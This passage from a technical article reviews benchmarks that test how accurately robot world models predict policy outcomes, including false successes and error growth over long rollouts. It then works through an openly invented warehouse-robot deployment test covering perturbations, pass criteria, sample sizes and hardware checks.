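| Policy B | 75 | 3 of 25 | 78 |

A developer who relied on the model would choose policy A. If the model had shown 40% of the failures as successes for both policies, B would have scored 85 and kept its lead.

But even a constant bias distorts a robustness test. If policy A's 70 successes came from a test with camera noise, and it succeeded 90 times with clean images, its true retention ratio would be 70/90, or 78%. A model that showed 40% of the failures as successes in both conditions would give 82 and 94 successes, a ratio of 87%.

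### WorldOracle: replaying real actions

*WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares predicted videos with 335 real recordings. Each world model received the first image and the recorded actions, then generated the rest of the video. In 275 recordings, people operated one of two robots (AgiBot G2 or YAM) or used their own hands. These recordings each last about two minutes and contain several attempts at picking fruit, hanging towels, pouring water or moving drawers. About 40% of the attempts fail. In the other 60 recordings, a policy controlled the AgiBot.

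The researchers tested IRASim, Ctrl-World, DreamDojo, GE-Sim 2.0 and Cosmos 3 on the robots, and JointControlVideo, OSCAR and Cosmos 3 on the human hands. Each video received up to four scores from 0 to 100:

- **Physical correctness:** a vision-language model checks the image at the end of each attempt against statements that were true of the real image, such as "The banana is on the table."
- **Spatial alignment:** how close the arm and the objects are to their real positions.
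- **Local fidelity:** how closely the arm and the objects resemble the real ones.
- **Multi-view coherence:** whether the arm is in the right place in all three camera views, for models that generate them.

In the first 30 seconds of the AgiBot recordings with a human operator, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for alignment of the arm but only 45.4 for alignment of the objects. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1, and every other model also scored higher for the arm than for the objects. An arm or object scores 100 if its typical displacement is at most 30 pixels and 0 if it is 150 pixels or more, with a deduction for uncertain matches.

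The commands largely determine where the arm goes, but the object's movement depends on whether and how the gripper touches it. In one fruit-picking example, the real gripper closes on nothing while the predicted one lifts the fruit. The published scores don't separate this error from the opposite one, where a successful grasp is predicted to fail, so they don't show how many failed grasps the models predicted as successes. Physical correctness also covers objects the robot never touched, which a model can get right by predicting no change.

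### The decline over two minutes

All the models did worse on full recordings than on the first 30 seconds. The table shows this for the AgiBot with a human operator. The overall score averages the first three measures.

| Model | Physical correctness: 30 seconds | Full recording | Overall: 30 seconds | Full recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
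| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Errors accumulate in any long rollout, but faster in some models than in others. Cosmos 3 had the second-highest overall score up to 60 seconds, but IRASim overtook it at 70 seconds. A developer who needs two-minute predictions could therefore choose the wrong model after a 30-second test.

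GE-Sim 2.0's lead may come partly from its input, which marks the commanded arm positions in each camera image. It also started from a version trained on an earlier AgiBot robot, and some of its developers worked on the benchmark. Its lead over the next-best model shrank from 19.9 points to 6.8 on YAM.

### Too few failures in the training data

The usual explanation for why a world model shows a missed grasp as a success is that successes dominate its training data. If the fruit ends up in the gripper in nearly every recording, the model can learn to predict a successful grasp whenever the gripper closes near a fruit. Accumulating errors explain why predictions get worse, but not why a miss would turn into a success.

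Duan and colleagues designed their data with this risk in mind. About 20% of the attempts in their AgiBot training recordings fail or go poorly, half the share in the test. But they didn't train models with different shares of failures, so their results don't show whether the explanation is right.

1X provides more direct evidence from its own world model. Without examples of failure, the model moved objects into positions that were easier to grasp and misjudged how close the gripper had to be. Failures from real policy runs helped most, while those staged by human operators had obvious biases and didn't help the model recognise difficult cases. 1X doesn't give numbers for this comparison.

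### WorldSimProbe: does the arm follow its commands?

A wrong outcome can start with a wrong arm movement. Co, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *WorldSimProbe*, separated these errors in more than 18,000 test cases, using three conventional robot simulators as the reference. To score arm movement in two of their five tests, they compared how the arm's pixels move in the predicted and simulated videos:

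$$\text{score} = 100 \times \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{\text{error in predicted motion}}{\text{size of simulated motion}}\right)$$

If the simulated arm moves 10 pixels and the prediction is off by 4, the score is 60. (The full formula also has a lower limit on the denominator, so that tiny movements don't distort the score.) The table gives the lowest and highest scores among six models in the three simulators:

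| Test | What the world model has to do | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small changes | Change the video by the right amount when a command changes slightly | 32.6 | 77.0 |
| Actions from another task | Move the arm as commanded, even if the movement doesn't suit the scene | 41.5 | 82.5 |
| Different operators | Reproduce the movements of various people and policies | 35.3 | 78.2 |
| No contact | Leave an object still if nothing moves it | 37.1 | 77.5 |
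| Contact | Show the right kind of interaction, such as pushing or dropping | 15.8 | 30.2 |

The contact test has eight kinds of interaction, so random guessing would score about 12.5% if all were equally common. The models showed tapping correctly in 41% to 57% of cases but almost never showed shaking correctly.

The hardest cases in the no-contact test looked like successful contacts, but the commands couldn't produce one, as when a gripper reaches an object but doesn't close. On average, the models kept the object still in only 38.6% of these cases, compared with 75.0% of cases where the researchers had added a distracting object. Some of the errors were videos in which the arm barely moved, which also scored zero. But in a preliminary look at sample videos, Co and colleagues rarely saw a model miss a contact that should have occurred, which suggests that false contacts are more common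 than missed ones.

The most worrying result for robustness tests comes from a block-stacking task in which researchers increased an error in the commands until the robot kept failing. This happened at an error of 0.05 in the simulator, but at 0.374 in the world model LingBot-VA and 1.78 in Cosmos 3, about 7 and 36 times as much. A developer who used these models to test tolerance for inaccurate motors would greatly overestimate it, although the result covers one task and two models. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) includes a similar example, in which a predicted wrist turns in the right direction but not far enough.

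Unfamiliar actions also made the predictions less accurate. All six models scored 10.8 to 16.1 points higher on movements from policies late in training than on those from the same kind of policy early in training. World models may therefore test weak policies less accurately than strong ones.

An automatic judge can add its own bias. A vision-language model scored the arm as having followed unusual commands in 91.7% of videos, compared with 42.2% for human judges. A video that correctly shows a mistake may therefore still count as a success.

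Newer models perform better. *PrimeSim* (2026) reports a no-contact score of 85.7 in the LIBERO simulator, compared with 77.5 for Ctrl-World, and a contact score of 37.1, compared with 25.0. These are the developers' own results, and even with the higher contact score, the model gets most interactions wrong.

### Useful rankings from imperfect predictions

A world model can identify the better policy even if it predicts some runs incorrectly. 1X measures "alignment", the share of attempts for which its model correctly predicts success or failure. Guessing would give 50%. On a task with objects on shelves, alignment was 63%, and it rose to 71% when 1X added training data from another task.

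According to 1X, a model with 70% alignment picks the better of two policies 90% of the time if their real success rates differ by 15 percentage points. A simple calculation shows how this could work. If the model misjudges 30% of successes and 30% of failures, a policy with a real success rate of p has a predicted rate of

$$0.7p + 0.3(1 - p) = 0.3 + 0.4p$$

The 15-point difference shrinks to 6 points, but the better policy still scores higher. With success rates near 50%, about 230 predicted runs per policy would rank the two correctly 90% of the time. Fewer than 40 runs per policy would be enough on a real robot, but predicted runs don't take up robot time. The calculation assumes that the model makes the same errors for both policies. This assumption fails for policies A and B in the earlier example, so more runs would only make the wrong ranking look more certain.

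1X also compared predicted and real scores on a task in which a robot drops objects into an opening. The operators didn't know which version of the policy they were running. Versions with clearly higher predicted scores were likely to do better on the real robot, though the predicted and real differences weren't always the same size. 1X shows this in graphs but gives no correlation coefficient.

Guo and colleagues ran three policies both in Ctrl-World and on a real arm, with tasks such as folding a towel and closing a laptop. The policies followed instructions about as well in the model as they did in reality. But Ctrl-World tended to underestimate how often the robot completed the task, the opposite of the bias in the cup example. It simulated collisions and sliding objects poorly, and it sometimes didn't show a policy trying again after a miss, which the real robot often did. Unlike a model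 trained only on successes, Ctrl-World was also trained on failures, which made up about 20% of its recordings.

Ctrl-World's predictions were accurate enough to improve a policy. The researchers generated 400 videos per task, kept 25 to 50 that people judged successful, and trained the policy on those. The policy's success rate with unfamiliar objects and instructions rose from 38.7% to 83.4%.

Both reports come from the models' own developers. Guo and colleagues used a new room and new camera positions, but neither report describes tests with blocked paths, delayed actions or sensor noise. Ranking policies well under normal conditions is weak evidence that a model would rank them correctly under these perturbations.

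### StressDream: searching for a bad outcome

The same action can have several outcomes. A robot that drops an open bag of coffee beans from a height may or may not spill them. Video models like Ctrl-World represent this uncertainty by generating each video from a large set of random numbers, called noise. Different numbers can give different outcomes for the same actions. If the beans spill in 5% of a model's videos, there is about a 60% chance that none of ten random videos will show a spill.

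Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for such outcomes by adjusting the noise:

1. Generate a video from random noise ε and the robot's planned actions.
2. Ask a vision-language model whether the video shows a given event, such as spilled beans.
3. Calculate how to change the noise so that "yes" becomes more likely.
4. Make a small change in that direction, keeping the noise statistically similar to ordinary random noise.
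5. Generate a new video and repeat, 10 times for the robot arm and 20 for driving.

Each change follows

$$\varepsilon_{\text{new}} = \varepsilon + \eta \nabla_{\varepsilon}\left[C_{\text{event}} + C_{\text{plausible}}\right]$$

where η is the step size. C_event rises as "yes" becomes more likely than "no", and C_plausible falls if the noise develops patterns or an unusual overall size. For the robot arm, the noise has 57,600 numbers, so its length as a vector should stay close to the square root of 57,600, or 240. Without this restriction, the search can produce distorted videos of events that the model would hardly ever generate.

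The researchers first tested StressDream on a simulated car that randomly steers the wrong way 20% of the time. Because they knew the car's exact dynamics, they could check which action sequences could really lead to a crash. StressDream found most of these sequences and raised few false alarms. Without the plausibility term, it often predicted crashes that couldn't happen.

Seo and colleagues then applied the method to a fine-tuned version of Ctrl-World, using 100 action sequences that had failed on a real robot. The model predicted 94% of the failures, up from 54%. Random predictions were often too optimistic here, although Guo and colleagues had found the opposite bias in the original model. In the example with the cup, 94% would mean finding about 28 of the 30 failures instead of 18. StressDream also predicted failure for some sequences that had succeeded. Seo and colleagues argue that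 many of these were risky and had succeeded by luck, so they don't count them all as false alarms.

The predictions also helped train a better policy. The researchers took 40 successful demonstrations per task and gave a tenth of the normal weight to those that StressDream could turn into failures. The success rate on the real robot rose from 39% to 71%, and the policy did better on every task than one trained with equal weights. The tests cover chance outcomes of given actions, such as spills, but not late commands or noisy cameras.

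### Why plausibility needs an outside check

StressDream's plausibility term limits the search to what is plausible under the world model, which may differ from what is physically possible. Seo and colleagues show this with two versions of a driving model. In a near-collision, the other car vanished in the version trained without crashes, while the version trained on crashes showed the collision. A developer with only the first version might conclude that the manoeuvre was safe, and steering the model would not reveal the crash, however much they tried.

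A world model can also show failures that could never happen. If it lets a gripper move objects without touching them, StressDream may find a spill that is physically impossible. The developer might then discard a good policy or give less weight to a useful demonstration.

Developers therefore need to compare the predicted outcomes with real recordings, a reliable physics simulator or hardware tests. A few hardware runs can confirm that a predicted failure is possible, but they can't easily rule it out. If a robot repeats the action 20 times without a spill, the true spill rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

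## Designing a test before deployment: a worked example

A company about to deploy a robot in a warehouse has to turn findings like these into one test and one decision. The robot in this example is invented, as are its logs, settings and results. Only the findings credited to named works are real.

The robot drives to a shelf at up to 1.5 m/s, picks an item with its arm and puts it in a tote on its back. It takes ten camera images per second. A CEM planner uses a learned world model to choose the robot's movements. It replans every 0.4 seconds and takes about 0.1 seconds to compute each plan. A separate laser scanner cuts the power if anything comes within 0.3 m, after which a worker has to restart the robot.

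### Perturbations from the operating logs

The company has logs of 100,000 trips by its older robots. The testers sort the recorded faults by type. For each type, they set the mild, moderate and severe test levels at the 50th, 95th and 99th percentiles of severity in the logs.

| Perturbation (illustrative) | Share of trips | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart blocks the aisle | 1 in 50 | Appears 8 m ahead | 4 m | 2.5 m |
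| Late images | 1 in 20 | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 0.6 s |
| Late commands | 1 in 100 | 0.1 s | 0.2 s | 0.3 s |
| Image noise (standard deviation) | 1 in 30 | 5 brightness levels | 10 | 20 |
| Camera knocked out of place | 1 in 200 | 0.5 cm | 1 cm | 2 cm |
| Cart and late images together | 1 in 400 | Both mild | Both moderate | Both severe |

Physical units make these settings comparable between robots. In LIBERO-MOR, Chen and colleagues shift the camera by up to 1, 3 or 5 cm, but they count action delays in steps. A three-step delay lasts 0.3 seconds on a robot that executes ten commands per second, but 0.15 seconds on one that executes twenty.

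The logs also record which faults occur together. Carts and late images coincide in 1 trip in 400, compared with the 1 in 1,000 expected if they were unrelated. The rate is higher because robots queuing behind a cart all use the same wireless access point.

Logs have gaps, though. A near miss may leave no record, and the new planner may use aisles that the older robots avoided. So the testers also ask warehouse workers what goes wrong, and they add one rare but dangerous event to the test, a person stepping out from behind a shelf.

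The timing of a fault also matters. In LIBERO-MAX, Zhang and colleagues trigger each change when the robot's hand comes close to the target, so that fast and slow policies meet it at the same stage of the task. One policy, X-VLA, succeeded 12.4% of the time when the camera shifted during the task and 1.3% when the same shift was present from the start. In the warehouse test, the cart appears when the robot reaches the stated distance, but the camera shifts before the trip begins, as it would if knocked during loading.

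### Checking that each task remains solvable

An ordinary route search on the true map shows whether a route is still open and whether the robot can finish within the 120-second limit. Of 220 generated tasks, 12 have no open route once the cart is in place, and 8 need a detour that takes too long. The other 200 form the main test. The testers keep the 20 impossible tasks for a separate check that the robot stops safely and calls for help.

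An open route isn't enough if the robot can't stop in time. With speed v and braking deceleration b, it needs

$$\text{stopping distance} = v \times \text{delay} + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

At 1.5 m/s, with images 0.6 seconds late and braking at 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 0.9 m for the delay plus 0.75 m for braking, or 1.65 m. The cart appears 2.5 m ahead and the scanner reacts at 0.3 m, which leaves 2.2 m, so an ideal controller could stop in time. If the cart appeared 1.8 m ahead, only 1.5 m would be left. No controller could then avoid an emergency stop, and the failure would provide no information about the world model.

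A scene can pass checks on individual properties and still contain an impossible task. Zhang and colleagues test their changed scenes for stable objects, reachable positions, visibility and collisions, but note that these checks don't show that a robot can complete every task. Sinha goes further in MapShift by having a reference solver complete each task. The warehouse test does the same, using a conventional planner that knows the true map and the position of every object.

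### Pass criteria, written beforehand

Even simple tasks need an exact definition of success. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of the three observers called this a failure and the third called it a success. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recommend that the behaviour's designer write the criteria before the test and somebody else apply them, because this exposes ambiguous wording.

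For the warehouse robot, an episode succeeds if the ordered item is in the tote within 120 seconds, nothing else has fallen off the shelf, and the robot has neither touched an obstacle or person nor triggered the scanner. The company then sets five conditions for deployment:

- **Clean success:** the 95% interval for the success rate starts at 85% or higher.
- **Robustness:** for every severe perturbation, the 95% interval for the drop in success lies entirely below 10 percentage points.
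- **Safety:** there are no collisions, and at most 4 emergency stops in 200 episodes.
- **Recovery:** after a cart appears, the median time until the robot is moving along an open route is at most 15 seconds.
- **Computing delay:** 99% of plans are ready within 0.2 seconds.

The robustness condition requires evidence that the drop in success rate is small. Requiring only that the test find no significant drop would make a test with fewer runs easier to pass. For example, the difference between nine successes in ten clean runs and seven in ten perturbed runs isn't significant, but the true drop could easily be 20 percentage points.

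Computing delay needs its own limit because success rates may not reflect it if the simulation pauses while the planner computes. The simulator must keep running during that time. On a real robot, slow decisions can lower the success rate. In *NavRL++* (2026), a navigation policy did only slightly worse when it ran five times per second, but its success rate fell significantly at twice per second.

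The evaluator also records four stages for each trip: reaching the aisle, reaching the shelf, gripping the item and placing it in the tote. Kress-Gazit and colleagues compared two policies on putting an energy bar on a tray. The first succeeded in 13 of 20 runs and the second in 14. Six of the first policy's seven failures came from poor grasps, while the second grasped the bar every time but failed to put it on the tray in six runs. Developers would need to improve grasping in the first policy and placing in the second, which they couldn't tell from the success rates alone.

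### Comparison arms and what they indicate

The main comparison is between clean and perturbed runs of the complete robot. Two further switches help to explain a failure. The testers can replace the learned model with oracle dynamics, and they can turn replanning off, so that the robot carries out its first plan to the end. Combining the three switches gives eight arms:

| | Learned, replanning on | Learned, replanning off | Oracle, replanning on | Oracle, replanning off |
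|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Normal operation | How far one learned plan gets | What the planner can achieve | How far one accurate plan gets |
| Perturbed | **Main test** | Whether new images help | Whether better predictions help | Whether an accurate plan survives the fault |

The oracle starts from the true state at the moment the camera took the latest available image. This removes errors made by the encoder and predictor, but a late image is still late. The pattern of results then suggests where to look:

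| Result under the perturbation | Likely source |
|---|---|
| Success returns when the images are clean and current | Sensor, or an encoder that can't handle its faults |
| The images are already good, and success returns with oracle dynamics | World model |
| Success stays low with good images and oracle dynamics, but the reference planner succeeds | Planner |
| The reference planner fails too | Task |
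| Success rises when replanning is off | Repeated corrections based on outdated information |

The test needs the clean arms because a weak planner can hide a poor model. If the planner is at fault, its horizon is a good first thing to check. In the maze from *Evaluating world models like they will ship*, the success rate was 0% when the planner looked 5 steps ahead, 90% at 10 steps and 100% at 15, and longer horizons only added computing time.

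A test that compares only replanning on and replanning off can miss a better interval in between. Zhang and colleagues had X-VLA execute between 2 and 16 actions before it received a new image. When something changed during the task, it succeeded 10.8% of the time with 2 actions and 39.2% with 16, so more frequent replanning isn't always better.

### The exposure log

For every plan, the software records when the camera took the newest image, when the planner received it, which command the planner chose and which one the wheels executed. For every episode, it records whether the fault occurred and whether it reached the planner. Lee and Zhang needed such a log to discover that random frame loss often had not removed the newest image.

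Zhang and colleagues report the share of episodes that reached the change and the share in which the policy then received a new image. Both were between 87.7% and 96.6% for the policies they tested. They still count every episode in the success rate. The warehouse test does the same, because leaving out unexposed episodes would also leave out those in which the robot crashed before it reached the cart. A separate success rate for exposed episodes helps with diagnosis.

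### How many runs?

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in success from 90% to 80%. It accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of finding a real fall of this size. If the clean and perturbed runs use different starts, the number of runs per arm is

$$n = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right]^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.9, 0.8 and 0.85, the result is 199 runs per arm, or 398 in total.

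A paired test needs fewer runs because it depends on how many outcomes flip. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey that proposes an evaluation protocol for robot hands, gives the formula for McNemar's test, which compares the flips in the two directions:

$$n_{pairs} = \frac{\left[1.96\sqrt{\pi_d} + 0.84\sqrt{\pi_d-\delta^2}\right]^2}{\delta^2}$$

Here π_d is the share of pairs with different outcomes, and δ is the difference in success rates. If 12% of tasks flip from success to failure and 2% flip the other way, π_d is 0.14, δ is 0.10, and the test needs 108 pairs. Each pair takes two runs, so the total is 216 runs, a reduction of 46%.

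Pairing saves more runs when the paired outcomes are more similar. If the outcomes were unrelated, 18% of pairs would flip from success to failure and 8% from failure to success, and the test would need 202 pairs. Testers can estimate the actual flip rates with a small pilot. In simulation, they can also reuse the same clean runs as the comparison for several perturbations. Chen and colleagues, for example, compare 200 clean episodes with all 66 combinations of perturbation and severity.

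The warehouse test uses 200 pairs per severe perturbation. If the true drop is 3 points, with 6% of tasks flipping to failure and 3% to success, the robot has an 80% chance of meeting the robustness condition with 143 pairs. Because the condition requires clear evidence, a robot with a true drop of 6 points and the same total share of flips would meet it only about half the time with 200 pairs, even though 6 points is below the limit.

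These calculations assume independent tasks. Ten trips to the same shelf share its lighting and layout, so they provide less information than trips to ten shelves. With 20 shelves, ten trips to each and a correlation of 0.1 between trips to the same shelf, 200 trips provide about as much information as 105 independent ones. The plan therefore uses a different shelf position for each task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, similarly advises that when sites differ a lot, testing more sites or conditions may be more valuable than repeating the training with more random seeds.

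### Many comparisons

Six perturbations at three severities give 18 comparisons. If none of the perturbations did any harm and the comparisons were independent, testing each at the 5% level would give a 60% chance of at least one false alarm.

The testers first run 40 pairs at each severity to find which settings deserve more attention. A test this small can't confirm that a perturbation does harm. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, even a fall from 50% to 30% with 40 runs per arm gives a retention ratio with an interval of 0.34 to 1.06, which includes 1, or no change.

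The six severe settings then get the full 200 pairs. To claim that a particular perturbation is harmful, the testers use Holm's method. They compare the smallest of the six p-values with 0.05/6, the next with 0.05/5, and so on until one exceeds its threshold. At the strictest threshold, 0.05/6, the example above would need 167 pairs instead of 108.

The decision to deploy doesn't need this correction, because the robot has to pass every comparison. A robot whose true drop exceeds 10 points under one perturbation has about a 2.5% chance of passing that comparison, and adding more comparisons can't raise its chance of passing overall. However, adding them makes it more likely that a good robot fails one by chance.

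### Combined perturbations

Testing faults one at a time can miss combinations that are dangerous. In *NavRL++*, late actions alone had a smaller effect, but the combined perturbations raised control effort. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a stronger example from the manipulation benchmark THE COLOSSEUM, where single changes reduced success by a third to a half and all the changes together reduced it by more than three quarters.

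The five single perturbations form ten pairs, or 90 combinations with three severities each. The company can't test them all thoroughly, so it chooses the one that its logs show occurring more often than chance would predict. The test runs the same 200 starts clean, with a cart, with late images and with both. If the two effects simply multiplied, the success rate with both would be

$$\frac{\text{success with cart} \times \text{success with late images}}{\text{clean success}}$$

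A much lower rate means that one fault makes the other worse.

### Rare but severe failures

Zero collisions in 300 runs doesn't mean a collision rate of zero. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing none is (1 − r)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5% at

$$r = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

so the data still allow a rate of about 1%. For a fleet that makes 2,000 trips a day, that could mean 20 collisions daily. For rates near 0 and 1, *Physical AI* recommends Wilson or exact Clopper–Pearson intervals. The two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval here ends at 1.2%.

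In the logs, a person steps out close to a robot on only 1 trip in 500, so testing on ordinary trips would be inefficient. The testers instead simulate 3,000 of these encounters directly. If none ends in contact, the collision rate is below about 0.1% per encounter, or 1 in 500,000 trips. That could still mean up to one collision every 250 days, and it assumes that the simulated people move like real ones. The laser scanner therefore has to remain independent of the world model.

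Distances provide more information than a count of zero collisions. Kress-Gazit and colleagues suggest signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time and distance, which can also measure how close a robot came to breaking a rule, or by how much it broke it. If the rule is to stay at least 0.5 m from people, a run with a closest approach of 0.6 m scores +0.1, and a run with a closest approach of 0.35 m scores −0.15. Neither run includes a collision, but the robot came too close to a person in the second.

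### Illustrative results

The table shows the complete robot's results on the 200 tasks, with every perturbation at its severe setting. "Lost" counts tasks that succeeded in the clean run but failed under perturbation, and "gained" counts the reverse.

| Condition | Success | Lost / gained | Drop in points (95% interval) | Emergency stops | Median recovery | 99% of plans ready within |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
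| Clean | 188 (94%) | | | 1 | | 0.12 s |
| Cart | 178 (89%) | 14 / 4 | 5 (0.9 to 9.1) | 3 | 6 s | 0.14 s |
| Late images | 182 (91%) | 9 / 3 | 3 (−0.4 to 6.4) | 2 | | 0.12 s |
| Late commands | 180 (90%) | 11 / 3 | 4 (0.4 to 7.6) | 3 | | 0.12 s |
| Image noise | 184 (92%) | 7 / 3 | 2 (−1.1 to 5.1) | 1 | | 0.12 s |
| Camera moved | 156 (78%) | 35 / 3 | 16 (10.4 to 21.6) | 2 | | 0.13 s |
| Cart and late images | 128 (64%) | 63 / 3 | 30 (23.2 to 36.8) | 60 | 19 s | 0.14 s |

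The robot had no collisions in these runs or in the 3,000 encounters with people. The cart fault reached the planner in 180 of 200 episodes in both cart conditions, and the other faults reached it every time. The intervals use a simple approximation, and the Tango score interval that Lee and Zhang use is safer when few outcomes change between conditions.

The robot narrowly passes with a cart alone, which establishes that any harm from the cart is below the company's limit. The test doesn't establish that the cart alone does harm, because an exact McNemar test on the robot's 14 losses and 4 gains gives a p-value of 0.031, above Holm's threshold of 0.0125.

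The robot fails the test with the moved camera and the test that combines the cart with late images. In the combined test it succeeds 64% of the time, but it would succeed 86% of the time if the two effects multiplied. The median recovery time is also too long, because the testers counted the 60 emergency stops as episodes without recovery. Without those stops, the median would have been 8 seconds and the robot would have met that condition.

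For these two failures, the testers run the other arms on 100 of the tasks:

| Arm | Clean | Camera moved | Cart and late images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned dynamics, replanning on | 94% | 77% | 65% |
| Learned dynamics, replanning off | 84% | 69% | 9% |
| Oracle dynamics, replanning on | 97% | 96% | 66% |
| Oracle dynamics, replanning off | 95% | 95% | 10% |

When the camera is moved, oracle dynamics restore success because the oracle gets its positions from the simulator. The planner and the tasks are therefore fine, and the problem is how the encoder processes images taken from the new camera position.

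In the combined condition, perfect predictions hardly help, because the latest image may have been taken before the cart appeared, and no model can predict a cart from such an image. With a cart but current images, the robot succeeds 89% of the time, so the age of the images is the main cause of the failures.

The stopping distance explains the 60 emergency stops. An ideal controller has 0.55 m to spare, which the robot covers in 0.37 seconds. This robot takes 0.1 to 0.5 seconds to wait for its next plan and compute it. If these times are evenly spread, about a third of them exceed 0.37 seconds, which gives about 60 emergency stops in the 180 exposed episodes.

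### The deployment decision

The robot fails conditions set before anyone saw the results, so the company doesn't deploy it in this form and makes two changes. First, the robot slows to 1 m/s whenever its newest image is more than 0.3 seconds old. With images 0.6 seconds late and the longest planning time, it then needs 1.43 m to stop instead of 2.4 m. Second, the robot checks its camera against a floor marker before each shift and doesn't pick items if the camera has moved by more than 1 cm.

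Both changes need a new test, since slower trips may exceed the time limit and the testers haven't yet run the full test at a camera shift of 1 cm. They use 200 new tasks because the old ones helped to shape the changes, and reusing them would make the improved robot look better than it is. If the robot passes, the company tests it on hardware, and then runs a trial with a few robots in one part of the warehouse.

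### Do synthetic perturbations match real faults?

A sceptic could object that the test measures resistance to artificial faults, while the warehouse will produce real ones. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) supports this concern, having found that image classifiers' robustness to synthetic changes often differs from their robustness to natural ones.

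*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares the effects of synthetic and real corruptions on models that label every pixel of a street scene. Across models, average performance on 15 synthetic corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with performance on real photographs taken in bad conditions. The correlation was 0.867 for snow, but only 0.349 for fog and 0.270 for night, which was approximated by synthetic brightness changes. Even a high correlation shows only that the same models tend to do well in both tests, so a robot with a 5-point drop in simulation may have a larger or smaller drop in the warehouse.

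Robot studies give a similarly mixed picture:

- In *MolmoSpaces* (2026), simulated success at picking up objects had a correlation of 0.96 with real results. For opening and closing things, the correlation was positive but less certain.
- *THE COLOSSEUM* (2024) found a strong match between simulation and reality for at least 7 of 14 kinds of change.
- In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), perturbations that made a simulated robot fail early also tended to make the physical robot fail early, with a correlation of 0.617.

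The best reply is to claim less for the synthetic test. It can run the same task with and without a fault, which isn't possible in a real warehouse, and it can find likely failures cheaply. A failure in simulation gives the company something specific to check on hardware, and a robot that passes can move on to hardware testing. Neither result predicts how often the robot will fail in use.

Choosing corruptions carefully also makes synthetic tests more realistic. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) describes a method for selecting sets of corruptions that predict natural robustness better than existing sets. For the warehouse robot, the simplest improvement is to replay recorded delays and use photographs taken through its dirty lenses, instead of relying only on constant delays and Gaussian noise.

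### Hardware checks

The hardware test repeats the clean condition and the most important perturbations, with a foam cart in the aisle and 50 runs per condition. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* cites a Toyota Research Institute study that used the same numbers of runs, 50 on hardware and 200 in simulation. The testers match starting positions by laying a reference photograph over the live camera image. They alternate clean and perturbed runs within a session so that lighting and battery charge affect both equally.

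An assistant switches the image delay on or off according to a random list, and the person who places the items and scores the runs doesn't know the setting. *RoboArena* (2025) uses a similar double-blind procedure to compare policies. A blind test isn't possible with the cart, so the scorer has to rely on the written criteria.

A small number of runs can reveal a large problem. *Proprioception-Anchored Cross-Modal Pretraining for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Contact-Rich Assembly* (2026) describes a gear-assembly test with 20 runs per condition, in which a 2 cm camera shift reduced one policy's success rate from 90% to 10%. But 20 runs are too few to confirm good performance, since even 18 successes give a 95% confidence interval of 70% to 97% for the true success rate.

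Each hardware run takes up a worker's time, so it helps to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. But stopping an ordinary test at the first significant result produces too many false alarms. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, propose a test that allows early stopping. The evidence starts at 1 and changes after each pair:

$$X_{new} = X \times \left[1 + \xi\,(r_{clean} - r_{perturbed})\right]$$

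The r values are scores between 0 and 1, and ξ sets how strongly one pair counts. The threshold for concluding that the perturbation does harm is X = 20, which keeps the false-alarm risk below 5%. With ξ = 0.5, a flip to failure multiplies X by 1.5, a flip to success halves it, and equal results leave it unchanged. Eight flips to failure are enough to reach the threshold if there are no flips to success, and ten are needed if there is one.

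The scores can also give partial credit for the four stages of a trip. In five real-robot comparisons with a budget of 500 runs, the method needed 388 runs when it scored only success or failure and 286 when it gave partial credit. The method requires independent runs, so a loose wheel that affects every run in an afternoon would undermine its guarantee.

The testers also compare the pattern of weaknesses in simulation with the pattern on hardware. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) gives each perturbation d a value between 0, the least harmful, and 1, the most harmful:

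$$I_d = \frac{S_{max} - S_d}{S_{max} - S_{min}}$$

S_d is the success rate under that perturbation, and the other two values are the highest and lowest rates across perturbations. Suppose the original robot produced these results:

| Perturbation (illustrative) | Success in simulation | Sensitivity | Success on hardware | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart | 89% | 0.15 | 88% | 0 |
| Late images | 91% | 0 | 74% | 0.78 |
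| Camera moved | 78% | 1 | 70% | 1 |

The simulated tests are right about the main weakness, the camera, but understate the effect of late images. One possible reason is that real delays may come in bursts, whereas the simulated delay was constant. The company should correct the simulated delays and repeat those tests before relying on the results. The formula exaggerates small differences when all the success rates are close together, so the table includes the rates themselves.

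### When to test again

A pass applies only to the robot and warehouse that the company tested. Kress-Gazit and colleagues describe a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting positions. After somebody reorganised the laboratory, it failed in all eight runs from the same positions.

The company repeats the affected parts of the test after any of these events:

- a new version of the world model, planner or control software
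- a new camera, wheel type or wireless network
- a change to the shelves, lighting or range of items
- a month in which more than 1% of late images exceed the tested 0.6 seconds
- any collision, or more emergency stops than the test predicted

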